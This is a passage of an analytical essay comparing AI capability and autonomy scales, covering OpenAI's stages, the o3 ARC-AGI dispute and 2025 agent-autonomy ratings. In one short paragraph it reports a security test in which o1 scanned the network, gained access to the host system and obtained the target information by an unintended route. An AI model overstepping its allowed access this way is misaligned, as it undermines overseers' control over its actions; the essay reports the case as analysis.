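GPT-4 was behind both a stage-one product and a demonstration that seemed to belong to stage two. If OpenAI had trained GPT-4 further for the demonstration, the result was a new model, and the original could stay at stage one. If it had only given GPT-4 better instructions, more time or several attempts, the model was the same, and stage one was a rating of how people were using it. Public accounts don't establish which it did. Axios mentioned a separate Reuters report about Strawberry, an OpenAI project to build AI that could plan ahead and solve multi-step problems. That project produced o1 two months later.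 The demonstration may have been an early version of the same work, though Bloomberg's source did not link the two.

The name of stage one, "Chatbot", suggests that the stage rates how a model is used, since a company can build a chatbot on a strong model or a weak one. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI outlines plan for AGI*, OpenAI had already reached stage one with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3.5 at exams and programming but remained at stage one.

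John Burden, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, said in Business Insider's *OpenAI is reportedly nearing AI systems that can reason* (2024) that "we're still just at level one," whatever Altman wanted to say to generate hype. OpenAI had also placed itself at stage one, so the disagreement was about how close stage two was. Burden thought the systems available then appeared to do a tiny bit of reasoning, and that even this might be a mirage. He spoke two months before o1 came out, so he was not assessing that model.

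### The evidence for o1 at stage two

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, which is a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* explains that OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train o1 to write out a chain of intermediate steps. The preview outperformed GPT-4o in mathematics and coding.

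A week after the release, Altman spoke at a T-Mobile event. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* reports that he said o1's reasoning was taking OpenAI from the first stage to the beginning of the second. He compared o1 with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and expected an improvement similar to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

Altman was more definite at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, in early October. According to the rough transcript in Latent Space's *Building AGI in Real Time (OpenAI Dev Day 2024)* (2024), he said that the company "clearly got to level two" with o1. OpenAI had not released a newer version of o1 in the meantime, so the firmer wording may reflect his experience with unreleased versions, or just a different audience.

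He offered little evidence for it. He called o1 a very smart model that could do "really quite impressive Python tasks", though "Python" may be a transcription error. He said that anyone who compared o1 on a hard problem with GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had launched 11 months earlier, would see how fast progress was. He also asked whether anyone in the audience who had spent a lot of time with o1 felt definitively smarter than it, and whether they would bet on still feeling that way by o2. Nobody took the bet. None of this compares o1 with people with doctorates working without tools, as OpenAI's own definition requires.

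Better evidence was available from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics on which OpenAI had tested o1-preview. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* describes the model's marks in science as outstanding. The test is arguably harder than the definition requires, because its questions are not basic. The rule about tools was not much of a problem either, because developers' versions of o1 were also largely working without tools at the time. Altman and Kevin Weil, the chief product officer, told developers that o1 would get function calling, which lets a model use outside software, by the end of the year.

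But three sciences are a small part of problem solving, and Axios reported that o1 was most immediately valuable in mathematics, science and coding. Stage two seems fair for o1 in those fields, but Altman was more confident about its problem solving in general than the published results justified.

He told the DevDay audience that o1, a stage-two system, didn't feel like AGI in a few important ways, and that most of them probably wouldn't call a stage-three system AGI either.

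### Later models without an official stage

OpenAI does not appear to have announced a stage for o3, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra, so a claim that one of these models "is Level 3" or "is Level 4" is probably the speaker's own judgment.

The launch of Operator in January 2025 would have been a natural time to announce stage three, which is agents, because Altman introduced Operator as OpenAI's "first agent". According to GoTranscript's *Introducing Operator* (2025), a transcript of the launch video, Operator looked at a screenshot of a web browser, decided on a next step, clicked or typed, and took another screenshot to see the result. The presenters had it shop for groceries, look for basketball tickets and order pizza within about 15 minutes. It asked for confirmation before important steps such as a purchase. On OSWorld, a test of how well an AI navigates a computer's operating system,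 the model behind Operator scored 38.1%, compared with 72.4% for people.

Operator would qualify for stage three under the document's wording, "systems that can take actions". It would probably have failed the fuller definition, since nothing in the launch suggests that it could work for several days on a user's behalf. By July 2025, OpenAI had merged Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent, according to a note in the company's *Introducing Operator* (2025).

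By the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI was talking about AGI directly. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI believed the model likely marked the onset of AGI, and defined the term using OpenAI's charter definition, which predates the stages.

### Whether the stages measure one thing

A scale of degree needs a quantity that increases from one stage to the next, and it is hard to name one here. The stages describe talking, solving problems, acting, inventing and doing an organisation's work, which look more like five uses of AI than five amounts of something. People often have some of these abilities without the others. A courier can work for days without instructions but be unable to solve problems as well as someone with a doctorate. A mathematician may prove new theorems but be bad at running errands, and a chain of bakeries does the work of an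 organisation without inventing anything. AI systems can also skip stages. The protein program AlphaFold helps scientists make discoveries, which arguably satisfies the short definition of stage four, but it cannot hold a conversation, as stage one requires.

The best reply is that each stage may depend on the one before. Altman said in September 2024 that the most exciting thing about stage two was that it "enables level three relatively quickly". Weil explained why at DevDay: a model that can reason can break a hard problem into simpler ones and act on them. When an audience member asked whether OpenAI would build models specifically for agents, Altman answered that some things, such as tool use, had to be added, but that the best reasoning models would also make the best agents. Even Burden agreed that the later stages depend on reasoning. He thought the jump to systems that could reason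 would be "very significant" and the later jumps "essentially trivial".

Operator only partly supports this reply. It arrived four months after o1, which fits the scale's order. But one of its researchers said the team had built its model "off of GPT-4", the model behind the stage-one products, and trained it to use a screen, mouse and keyboard. The model produced what he called an inner monologue before each action, so it did some step-by-step reasoning. Using a computer takes some reasoning, but not necessarily as much as a person with a doctorate can manage, which is the standard for the stage below agents.

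The border between stages two and three was also unclear from the start, because o1, which Altman placed at the beginning of stage two, was already taking actions that nobody had spelled out for it. In a security test that Axios describes, o1 had to exploit a flaw in software on one machine. The software was not running, so o1 scanned the network, gained access to the system hosting the test and got the information it needed another way.

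Hannah Kirk, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Business Insider that an organisation's work requires coordination and social intelligence as well as reasoning. If so, improving a model's reasoning would not be enough to reach stage five, the top of the scale.

The evidence supports the claims that reasoning helps with the later stages and that OpenAI expected to reach them in this order. It doesn't show that any system at stage three must have the abilities of stages one and two, which would justify the ranking. The scale is therefore useful as a company's roadmap, but much less useful for comparing two systems developed in different ways, such as AlphaFold and ChatGPT.

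### Moving up one scale and not the other

OpenAI's move from stage one to stage two had no obvious counterpart on DeepMind's scale. Goldman noted in July 2024 that the DeepMind researchers recognised nothing above "Emerging". A general system must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks to rise above that level, but o1's gains were mainly in mathematics, science and programming. Large gains in a few fields can be enough to reach a stage based on problem solving without meeting DeepMind's requirement for breadth.

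Conversely, a model could rise to "Competent" on DeepMind's ladder while remaining a chatbot on OpenAI's. This would happen if its translations, summaries and factual writing improved until it beat the median practitioner at most of the tasks on a DeepMind-style list, but it remained poor at problems that need long reasoning.

Changing a model's harness can also change its rating on one scale but not the other. If Heron, the imaginary model from the earlier example, got software that let it spend a week arranging a user's travel, it would have a good claim to stage three. It would translate and program no better than before, so its ranking against the people who do that work would not improve.

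## December 2024 to April 2025: The dispute over whether o3 was AGI

OpenAI previewed o3, its next reasoning model after o1, on 20 December 2024. The argument over whether it was AGI began with its score on ARC-AGI (now called ARC-AGI-1), a set of coloured-grid puzzles designed outside OpenAI by the researcher François Chollet. GPT-4o had scored 5% and o1-preview 18%. At its most expensive setting, o3 scored 87.5%. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* (Goldman, 2024) reported that some people immediately asked whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Chollet answered that it had not.

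### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to judging an AI by its skill at particular tasks, because developers can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. We can assume that a person who plays chess well could learn other things too, because they had to learn chess, but we can't assume this of a chess program, whose skill may come from the intelligence of the people who wrote it.

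He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a specified range of tasks. The definition takes into account what the system knew beforehand (priors), how much practice it had (experience), and how far new situations differ from those it practised on (generalisation difficulty). In the formal version, an intelligent system trains on a task and produces a "skill program", which then handles new situations by itself. He attributed intelligence to the process that produces the program, even if the program is very good at the task.

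To compare two systems, a tester chooses tasks that both can learn, checks that they start with similar knowledge, and sets a target level of skill. The system that needs less experience to reach that level is more intelligent. If one learns a new card game in ten hands and the other needs ten million, the first is more intelligent even if they end up playing equally well.

Efficiency here means gaining a lot of skill from little information. Chollet mentions computing, time and energy as possible additions to the definition, but the main version leaves them out. A system that computes for a week to learn from three examples can therefore rate as highly as one that learns from them in a minute.

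*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that this efficiency is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it captures the whole intuitive notion. Chollet himself wanted a definition that researchers could turn into a test, and did not claim to have found the one true definition.

### How the puzzles work

Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of grids. A grid has up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and every cell has one of ten colours. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

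In one of Chollet's examples, a red shape moves towards a blue shape until they touch. Suppose that in the first pair, the red shape starts above the blue one and moves down three rows to reach it. The rule might be that red shapes fall, or that they move three cells. In the second pair, the red shape starts on the left and moves five columns to the right, which rules out both guesses. In both pairs, the red shape moves towards the blue one and stops when they touch, so if it starts below the blue one in the test grid, it must move up. The test-taker has to choose the size of the answer grid and fill in every cell correctly. The 2019 rules allowed three tries, while *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) gives the number as two.

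The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge. They rely on what psychologists call Core Knowledge, which people are born with or acquire very early, such as the understanding that objects hold together and persist, or that one thing can be inside another. Every puzzle has a different rule, so neither an AI nor its developers can prepare for a particular one.

By 2024, ARC Prize had 1,000 puzzles. It had published 400 for training and 400 for evaluation, and kept 100 fully private. It used the other 100, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models on their makers' servers, so those puzzles could have leaked.

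A system's score is the share of puzzles it solves. Every test-taker gets the same few examples, which controls for experience within a puzzle but not for what the system saw in training, so the score measures efficiency only indirectly. Chollet suggested that a better test would measure how much feedback a system needed before it could solve a puzzle reliably.

### What o3 scored and what it cost

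ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two sets of puzzles and two computing budgets. o3 produced 6 samples, or separate attempts, for each puzzle with the smaller budget and 1,024 with the larger one.

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | $26 | $2,680 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | $456,000 |
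| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | $167 | $66,772 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | $1,900 | $760,000 |

o3 scored 12 percentage points higher on the semi-private puzzles when it used about 170 times as much computation. It also took nearly 14 minutes per puzzle instead of just over one.

The costs are estimates, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. ARC Prize revised them twice in 2025, finally using the price of a later model, o3-pro, which was $80 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). It seems to have missed one figure, the $66,772 listed for the smaller run on the public puzzles. That run used 111 million tokens, which would cost about $8,900 at the o3-pro price, or $22 a puzzle. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the cost of the same run on launch day as $6,677. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle,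 so o3 cost more than a person even with the smaller budget.

Whether o3 matched people depends on which human score is used. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private puzzles, about ten points above o3's best result on the semi-private set, but Chollet and colleagues say the two sets may not be equally hard for people. *OpenAI’s Latest Model Shows AGI Is Inevitable. Now What?* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Salib, 2024) puts human performance at 85%, slightly below o3's best result. That figure was also the target for a $600,000 prize, and both human testers scored above it. Two people are too few to establish what a typical person would score, so the comparison supports little more than the claim that o3 was close to human level on these puzzles.

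OpenAI had also trained o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, or about 300. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not say how much the puzzles had helped. The blogger thezvi, in *o3, Oh My*, quotes OpenAI's Rythm Garg as saying that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data and that the team had not been thinking about ARC when it trained the model. A forum post called *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated* was more critical. "Cheated" seems too strong, because Chollet's original rules assumed that test-takers would have access to the whole training set, and the test puzzles were different. Other entrants had trained on far more puzzles, with one collection containing 400,000 ARC-like puzzles.

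Even so, the practice matters under Chollet's definition because it counts as experience. The huge computing bill matters much less, because the main definition ignores computing. o3's enormous general training also matters, but nobody has measured how much of it was relevant, so we can't calculate how intelligent o3 was in Chollet's sense, even with its exact score. After the o3 result, ARC Prize began requiring cost figures alongside scores. These are useful, but they measure a different kind of efficiency from the one he defined.

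### Who disputed the score, and who disputed what it meant

ARC Prize had run the test and accepted the score. It called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" because the model could combine what it had learned to solve new problems, while earlier language models mostly retrieved memorised patterns. Chollet guessed that o3 did this by searching through many possible lines of reasoning, but OpenAI had not disclosed how the model worked.

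ARC Prize nevertheless refused to call o3 AGI, and its disagreement with people who did was entirely about what the score meant. Even with the larger budget, the model failed about 9% of the public puzzles, which ARC Prize considered straightforward for people. Early tests also suggested that o3 might score under 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2, where a smart person with no training would get over 95%. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored below 3% on that test.

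Others doubted that the score showed much about reasoning. Thezvi quotes Mike Bober-Irizar, who found that language models did much worse on larger grids, while people did not. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing the solutions, o1-mini solved 80% fewer of them. Some of o3's gain may therefore have come from being better at keeping track of large grids. In *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, Beger, Fu and colleagues later tested o3 on simpler puzzles, each built around one concept, and asked it for the rule as well as the answer. In one case, o3 drew the right grid, but its rule ignored the intended concept, top versus bottom, and did not fit two of the examples.

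Gary Marcus, a critic of earlier AGI claims, was the main person to dispute the result itself. In *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, he said that o3 was not AGI and that the demonstration had received no outside scientific scrutiny. After the April release, he added in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate* that testers could not readily reproduce the score. But ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) says that the released o3 was a different model, with less compute and extra tuning for chat, so its lower scores don't show that the December figures were wrong. Marcus's objection about scrutiny was stronger, because although ARC Prize had verified the result, other researchers could not repeat the test on a model OpenAI never released.

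One claim that AGI had arrived came before o3. According to Windows Central, Vahid Kazemi, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, posted on X on 6 December 2024 that "we have already achieved AGI and it's even more clear with O1". *Have We Achieved General AI* (2024) reproduces the post. Kazemi gave this as his own opinion and conceded that OpenAI's models were not better than any human at any task, but said they were "better than most humans at most tasks". He did not cite or dispute any test results.

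Kazemi compared AI with people in general and required it to meet that standard on only a simple majority of tasks. A model could do so and still be at Level 1 on the DeepMind ladder, which compares systems with skilled adults from Level 2 upwards. *Have We Achieved General AI* finds the claim somewhat reasonable under Kazemi's definition but prefers to call language models multi-purpose narrow AI. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Employee Says They’ve “Already Achieved AGI”*, thought the definition convenient and pointed out that no AI could yet compete with human workers in any general way.

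On the day OpenAI released o3, the economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), "I think it is AGI, seriously." He told readers to ask the model lots of questions and then consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks altogether, without disputing any particular result, and said of AGI, "I know it when I see it."

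Cowen gave more detail in Marginal Revolution's *A note on o3 and AGI* (2025). He had asked o3 why early paintings by David Burliuk sell for more than late ones, and how Donald Trump's trade policy would affect Knoxville, Tennessee. He thought even human experts would struggle to match its answers. He admitted that o3 made mistakes and that quite simple questions could trick it, and said he did not mind if people declined to call it AGI.

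Cowen and Chollet both thought that o3 was impressive and that it failed at some things people find easy. Chollet thought those failures ruled out AGI, while Cowen thought the breadth of o3's strengths outweighed them. Cowen's questions also drew on wide knowledge, which Chollet had tried to keep out of his puzzles. Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*, called Cowen's argument "half-assed". The argument is hard to check because Cowen specified neither a list of questions nor a standard for the answers. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, who was more cautious. Mollick was unsure whether o3 was AGI but thought "Jagged AGI" a credible description of its uneven abilities.

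The physicist Anthony Aguirre had rated o3 in March 2025, before its release. His scale in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) has three relevant levels. "Human-competitive" systems perform tasks at the average human level, and his examples include o1. "Expert-competitive" systems perform most tasks at expert level, with significant but limited autonomy. Full AGI does roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level on its own, and he lists no examples of it.

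Aguirre placed o3 "possibly" at the middle level when used with tools and supporting software, at least for mathematics, programming and some hard sciences. He accepted the published results, including 88% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, where human experts average 70%, though he wrote that o3 "reportedly" solved ARC-AGI at human level. His caution was sensible because the public could not yet use o3. But his definition requires "most tasks", so an example limited to a few technical fields meets only part of it.

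### When a one-way test is sound

ARC Prize counted failure on its test as evidence against AGI, but did not accept success as proof of it. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a forum post, defends this kind of one-way test using hangman as an example. OpenAI's o4-mini could not play hangman, which the post takes as a sign that the model was far from AGI. But nobody would conclude that a later model was AGI just because it learned to play.

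The reasoning is sound if any AGI would pass the test and some lesser systems would pass it too. But whenever failing a test makes AGI less likely, passing must make it at least slightly more likely. Suppose a rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is AGI, and expects an AGI to pass 95% of the time and a lesser system to pass 40% of the time. If the model fails, the rater's estimate should drop to about 1%. If it passes, the estimate should rise to about 21%, which is roughly double but still well short of proof.

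Systems that nobody considered AGI could do well on ARC-AGI-1. By December 2024, a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could score 81% on the private puzzles. Chollet and colleagues found that the entries from 2020, nearly all of which searched through possible programs by brute force, had together solved 49% of them. They also estimated that an existing method could reach 85% by trying about 100 million programs per puzzle.

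It is less clear that every AGI would pass. If a model can reason through small grids but fails on large ones, it fails partly because it has trouble reading the puzzle. Aguilera Briones worries more broadly that the test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle and not general intelligence. Chollet and colleagues attributed years of slow progress on the puzzles to a lack of progress towards AGI, but the scores were probably not enough to support that conclusion. The hangman post makes a similar mistake when it says that the ARC-AGI-2 score conclusively disproves Cowen's claim. Cowen had already granted that simple questions could trick o3, and his idea of AGI did not require passing the test.

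Moving the threshold means saying that a pass would show AGI, then asking for more once a system passes. ARC Prize says it had repeated dozens of times in 2024 that its test was not decisive. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, agreed that Chollet and Mike Knoop, who ran the prize with him, had always been clear about this. ARC Prize had been working on its harder test, ARC-AGI-2, since 2022, so it did not invent that test in response to o3.

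Chollet's 2019 paper went further, saying that a human-level solver would let people teach an AI, from a handful of demonstrations, a wide range of tasks that normally require human-level intelligence. He expected that range to be close to the range of human thought, which is close to saying that a pass would show AGI. But he also called the claim highly speculative and warned that it might fail if the puzzles had unintelligent shortcuts. Brute-force programs later found such shortcuts. It was fair to drop the claim for that reason, but the contest's organizers promised progress "towards AGI" through a target score, which gave people some excuse for expecting more from a pass.

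ARC Prize wrote that AGI will be here when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. By this standard, ARC-AGI-2 and the later ARC-AGI-3 continue the search for such tasks, and they don't change the threshold. But nobody can prove that no such task exists, and a single odd puzzle would be enough to deny that AI had reached AGI. The DeepMind rule that a few ordinary failures disqualify a system has a similar problem. ARC Prize could make its standard usable by saying in advance how long test designers should search and how many such tasks they would have to find.

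## 2025: Agent autonomy levels, which rate the product more than the model

The argument over o3 was about what a model could do. By then companies had begun to sell agents, and during 2025 researchers published several scales for rating the agents' autonomy. Such scales predate language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The levels for self-driving cars belong to the same tradition.

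An autonomy level mostly describes a product. The same model can run in a chat window, where it responds only when someone types, or work through a list of jobs overnight with nobody watching.

### DeepMind's six levels of autonomy

The DeepMind paper that rated ChatGPT "Emerging AGI" has a separate scale for how people and AI divide the work. For each level of autonomy, Morris and colleagues predict how capable an AI must be before people are likely to use it successfully at that level.

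| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | AI likely to make it workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | None |
| 1: AI as a Tool | A person controls the task and automates the dull parts | Checking grammar with a program | Competent Narrow AI |
| 2: AI as a Consultant | The AI has a substantive role when a person invokes it | Having a language model summarise documents | Expert Narrow AI or Emerging AGI |
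| 3: AI as a Collaborator | Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals | Training with a chess program | Expert Narrow AI or Competent AGI |
| 4: AI as an Expert | The AI leads, and a person guides it or does subtasks | Using AI to advance research on protein folding | Expert AGI |
| 5: AI as an Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants (not yet achieved) | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence |

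"Exceptional" is the paper's newer name for the "Virtuoso" level. A narrow system generally needs a higher performance level than a general one to reach the same autonomy level, because a general system's performance varies across tasks. An "Emerging AGI" may already perform at Level 2 or 3 on some tasks, and people can give it more independence on those.

Morris and colleagues say that greater capability "unlocks" a way of working but does not determine it. In their example, someone who owns a car that can drive itself anywhere might still prefer one with no automation to teach a learner, take a driving test or drive for pleasure. Even in the self-driving car, a driver may have to take over when bad weather blocks the sensors. Similarly, developers could build AGI and then decide not to let it act freely.

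The claim works well for capable systems, which can have a low autonomy level. It is less clear that a weak system can't have a high one, since anyone can run a mediocre model in a loop without supervising it. Morris and colleagues avoid calling that Level 5 because their definition assumes that a fully autonomous AI acts as people intend without continuous oversight and consults them when appropriate. Their top level therefore includes a judgement about ability and good behaviour, which most later scales leave out.

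### The user's role

The best-known 2025 scale is by Feng and colleagues, in an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name each level after the role left to the user. They rated these systems from public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025.

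| Level | User's role | What the user controls | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work, and invokes or approves each action | ChatGPT Canvas, Microsoft Copilot, IdeaSynth |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over at any point | OpenAI Operator, Cocoa, Co-Gym |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and requests changes | Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent, GitHub Copilot Agent |
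| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockages and approves consequential actions | SWE Agent, Manus, Devin |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off | Voyager, The AI Scientist |

OpenAI's Operator is only at Level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, although OpenAI introduced it as its first agent and "Agents" is the third of the company's five stages. "Agent" is the highest level on DeepMind's autonomy scale. At that level, a fully autonomous AI decides when to consult people, while an agent at Feng and colleagues' highest level, Level 5, gives its user no way to contribute.

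To show that autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues describe one imaginary agent at five levels of autonomy, with the same model, tools, computer and user request each time. The user wants help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1, the user does the research, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand. At Level 2, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they split the tasks. At Level 3, the agent does most of the work and asks the user which literature to explore more deeply. At Level 4, the agent shows its plan without asking for comments, and interrupts only for things like a password or to confirm the format it has chosen for the report. At Level 5, the user makes the request and gets a finished report.

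Feng and colleagues also propose a test for assigning levels. A tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at Level 5. Otherwise, the tester repeats the tasks with increasing user involvement until the agent succeeds, and the amount of involvement it needed determines its level.

This test doesn't fit the rest of the essay very well because it partly measures ability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. Suppose an agent completes 70% of the tasks alone and 85% when a user is there to approve its actions. It is at Level 4 if the required success rate is 80% and at Level 5 if the rate is 60%, with no change in its design. Easier tasks would raise its level too.

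### Control of the program

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, focused on the software rather than the user in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). Their five-level scale depends on how much of a program's behaviour the model decides. They illustrate each level with a fragment of code and do not rate any named products.

- Simple processor: the program prints the model's output, which has no effect on what the program does next.
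- Router: the model chooses between paths that a developer has written.
- Tool call: the model chooses a function and the inputs to give it.
- Multi-step agent: the model also decides which step comes next and whether to continue.
- Fully autonomous agent: the model writes new code and runs it.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build agents at the top level. At the four levels below it, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent at the top level writes its own code and could create security breaches nobody foresaw.

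### Profiles and composite scores

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think one number is too little to describe an agent, so they rate autonomy and three other properties, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. Acting in a simulated world counts least, acting in the physical world counts most, and affecting the world only through people falls in between. Goal complexity is how well a system breaks a goal into parts and balances them. Generality is the range of tasks it can handle.

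| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo, which can only play Go, has the same autonomy rating as Claude with tools and a higher one than ChatGPT-3.5. It chooses its moves without supervision, whereas a user has to start each of ChatGPT's tasks and check the results. The Waymo car has the highest autonomy rating but is less general than either language model. Ranking these four systems by autonomy would be a poor guide to which is closest to AGI.

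The labels "chat only" and "with tools" matter because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a model in a particular set-up. They say the profile of a single model "may vary hugely" with its environment and the tools developers attach to it, and they recommend reassessing agents for each deployment.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) comes closest to a numerical scale. Its Autonomous AI (AAI) levels start with fixed automation at AAI-0 and reach full AGI at AAI-4, with superintelligence above that. Autonomy is one of ten scores. For each task, a tester counts the actions a system takes without interruption, divides by a cap and limits the result to 1. With a cap of 20, an agent that takes 10 actions before a person steps in scores 0.5. The tester then averages over tasks and rescales the result.

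Chojecki labels AAI-1 "AutoGPT-class", after an open-source program that runs a language model in a loop. AAI-1 requires an autonomy score of at least 0.5 on bounded tasks, some ability to plan, and at least three tools that work at least 60% of the time when conditions shift slightly. An AAI-1 system does not improve itself. Chojecki did not test AutoGPT or any other real agent, so the label is only a description.

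His thresholds show that an autonomy score based only on counting actions has little to do with intelligence. AAI-0 requires an autonomy score of 0.95 on scripted workflows, higher than the 0.90 required for full AGI. In a table of invented results, a scripted bot scores 0.98 on autonomy and an agent built on a language model scores 0.64. The bot never stops to ask anything because it only repeats a fixed routine.

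Chojecki deals with this by combining the ten scores in a weighted geometric mean, which penalises lopsided systems. In the invented results, the bot's overall index is 0.13 and the agent's is 0.40. But in his formula, a zero on any score makes the whole index zero. Both systems score zero for self-revision, as every AAI-1 system must, so both should have an index of zero.

### One model in three products

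Suppose a company sells Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, in three products. In a chat window, Heron answers messages and has no tools. In a coding tool, Heron decides which files to change, writes the new code and runs it, but the user must approve each change first. The third product is an unattended loop that handles a company's email overnight. Heron reads each message and decides whether to label it, forward it or send a standard reply. It can't write code, and the staff can only read the log or switch the loop off.

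| Product | User roles of Feng and colleagues | Program levels of Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Level 1, operator | Simple processor, the lowest level |
| Coding tool with approvals | Level 1, operator | Fully autonomous agent, the highest level |
| Unattended email loop | Level 5, observer | Multi-step agent, the second-highest level |

The scales disagree most about the coding tool. Feng and colleagues list approval before actions as a Level 1 control, however capable the agent is. Because Heron plans some of the work, a rater might go up to Level 2, but no higher. On the other scale, the tool matches the description of the top level because the model writes new code and runs it.

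The scales also rank the coding tool and the email loop in opposite orders. The loop runs with less supervision, while the coding tool is less constrained by what its developers wrote in advance. Which one is "more autonomous" depends on which of these the term refers to.

A rater could fairly object to the coding tool's high rating, because Mitchell and colleagues elsewhere define fully autonomous agents as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", and the approval step is surely a constraint. On that reading, the coding tool is a multi-step agent, the same rating as the email loop. Feng and colleagues' scale would still put the two products at or near opposite ends.

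All three products use the same model, Heron, but a small change to a product can change its rating a lot. Adding a setting that lets users turn off approvals would raise the coding tool to Level 4 on the user-role scale if it still stops to ask about anything, or Level 5 if it doesn't.

### Ratings of products on sale

The largest set of ratings for real products comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 30 agents available at the end of 2025. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept widely used, general-purpose products that met a minimum standard of autonomy. They rated the agents on Feng's user-role levels. The AI Agent Index (2025) website summarises the results by type of product.

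| Type of product | Number | Examples | Autonomy level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | ChatGPT Agent, Claude Code, Manus AI | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | Perplexity Comet, ChatGPT Atlas | 4 to 5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | Microsoft Copilot Studio, ServiceNow Agent | 1 to 2 during design, 3 to 5 once deployed |

These ratings are good evidence that autonomy levels depend more on the product than on the model. Nearly all 30 agents rely on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), yet their levels range from 1 to 5. Differences between versions within each family may account for some of the spread, but they can't explain why the business agents rise by at least one level when a company stops designing them and starts running them.

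Some of the Index's ratings are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Feng and colleagues put Manus at Level 4 in June 2025, but the Index groups it with chat applications, which it rates no higher than Level 3. Feng and colleagues put Operator, a browser agent, at Level 2 because its user could take over. The Index puts browser agents at Level 4 or 5, though presumably their users can also take over. Either the products changed in a few months or the Index's raters gave more weight to how rarely an agent asks for help.

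The minimum standard has a similar problem. Staufer and colleagues required at least "intermediate autonomy" as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it, meaning that a system does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. They treated this as equivalent to Level 2 on the user-role scale, where user and agent plan and do the work together. Going by the definitions, intermediate autonomy seems closer to Level 3. It is also odd that the range for chat applications starts at Level 1 if Level 2 was the minimum. Perhaps a product qualified in its most independent mode and the published range covers all its modes.

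Staufer and colleagues rated the agents from public documents, websites and demonstrations, without running experiments on their behaviour. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments. The levels therefore show how much independence a product appears to allow, but people may use much less of it.

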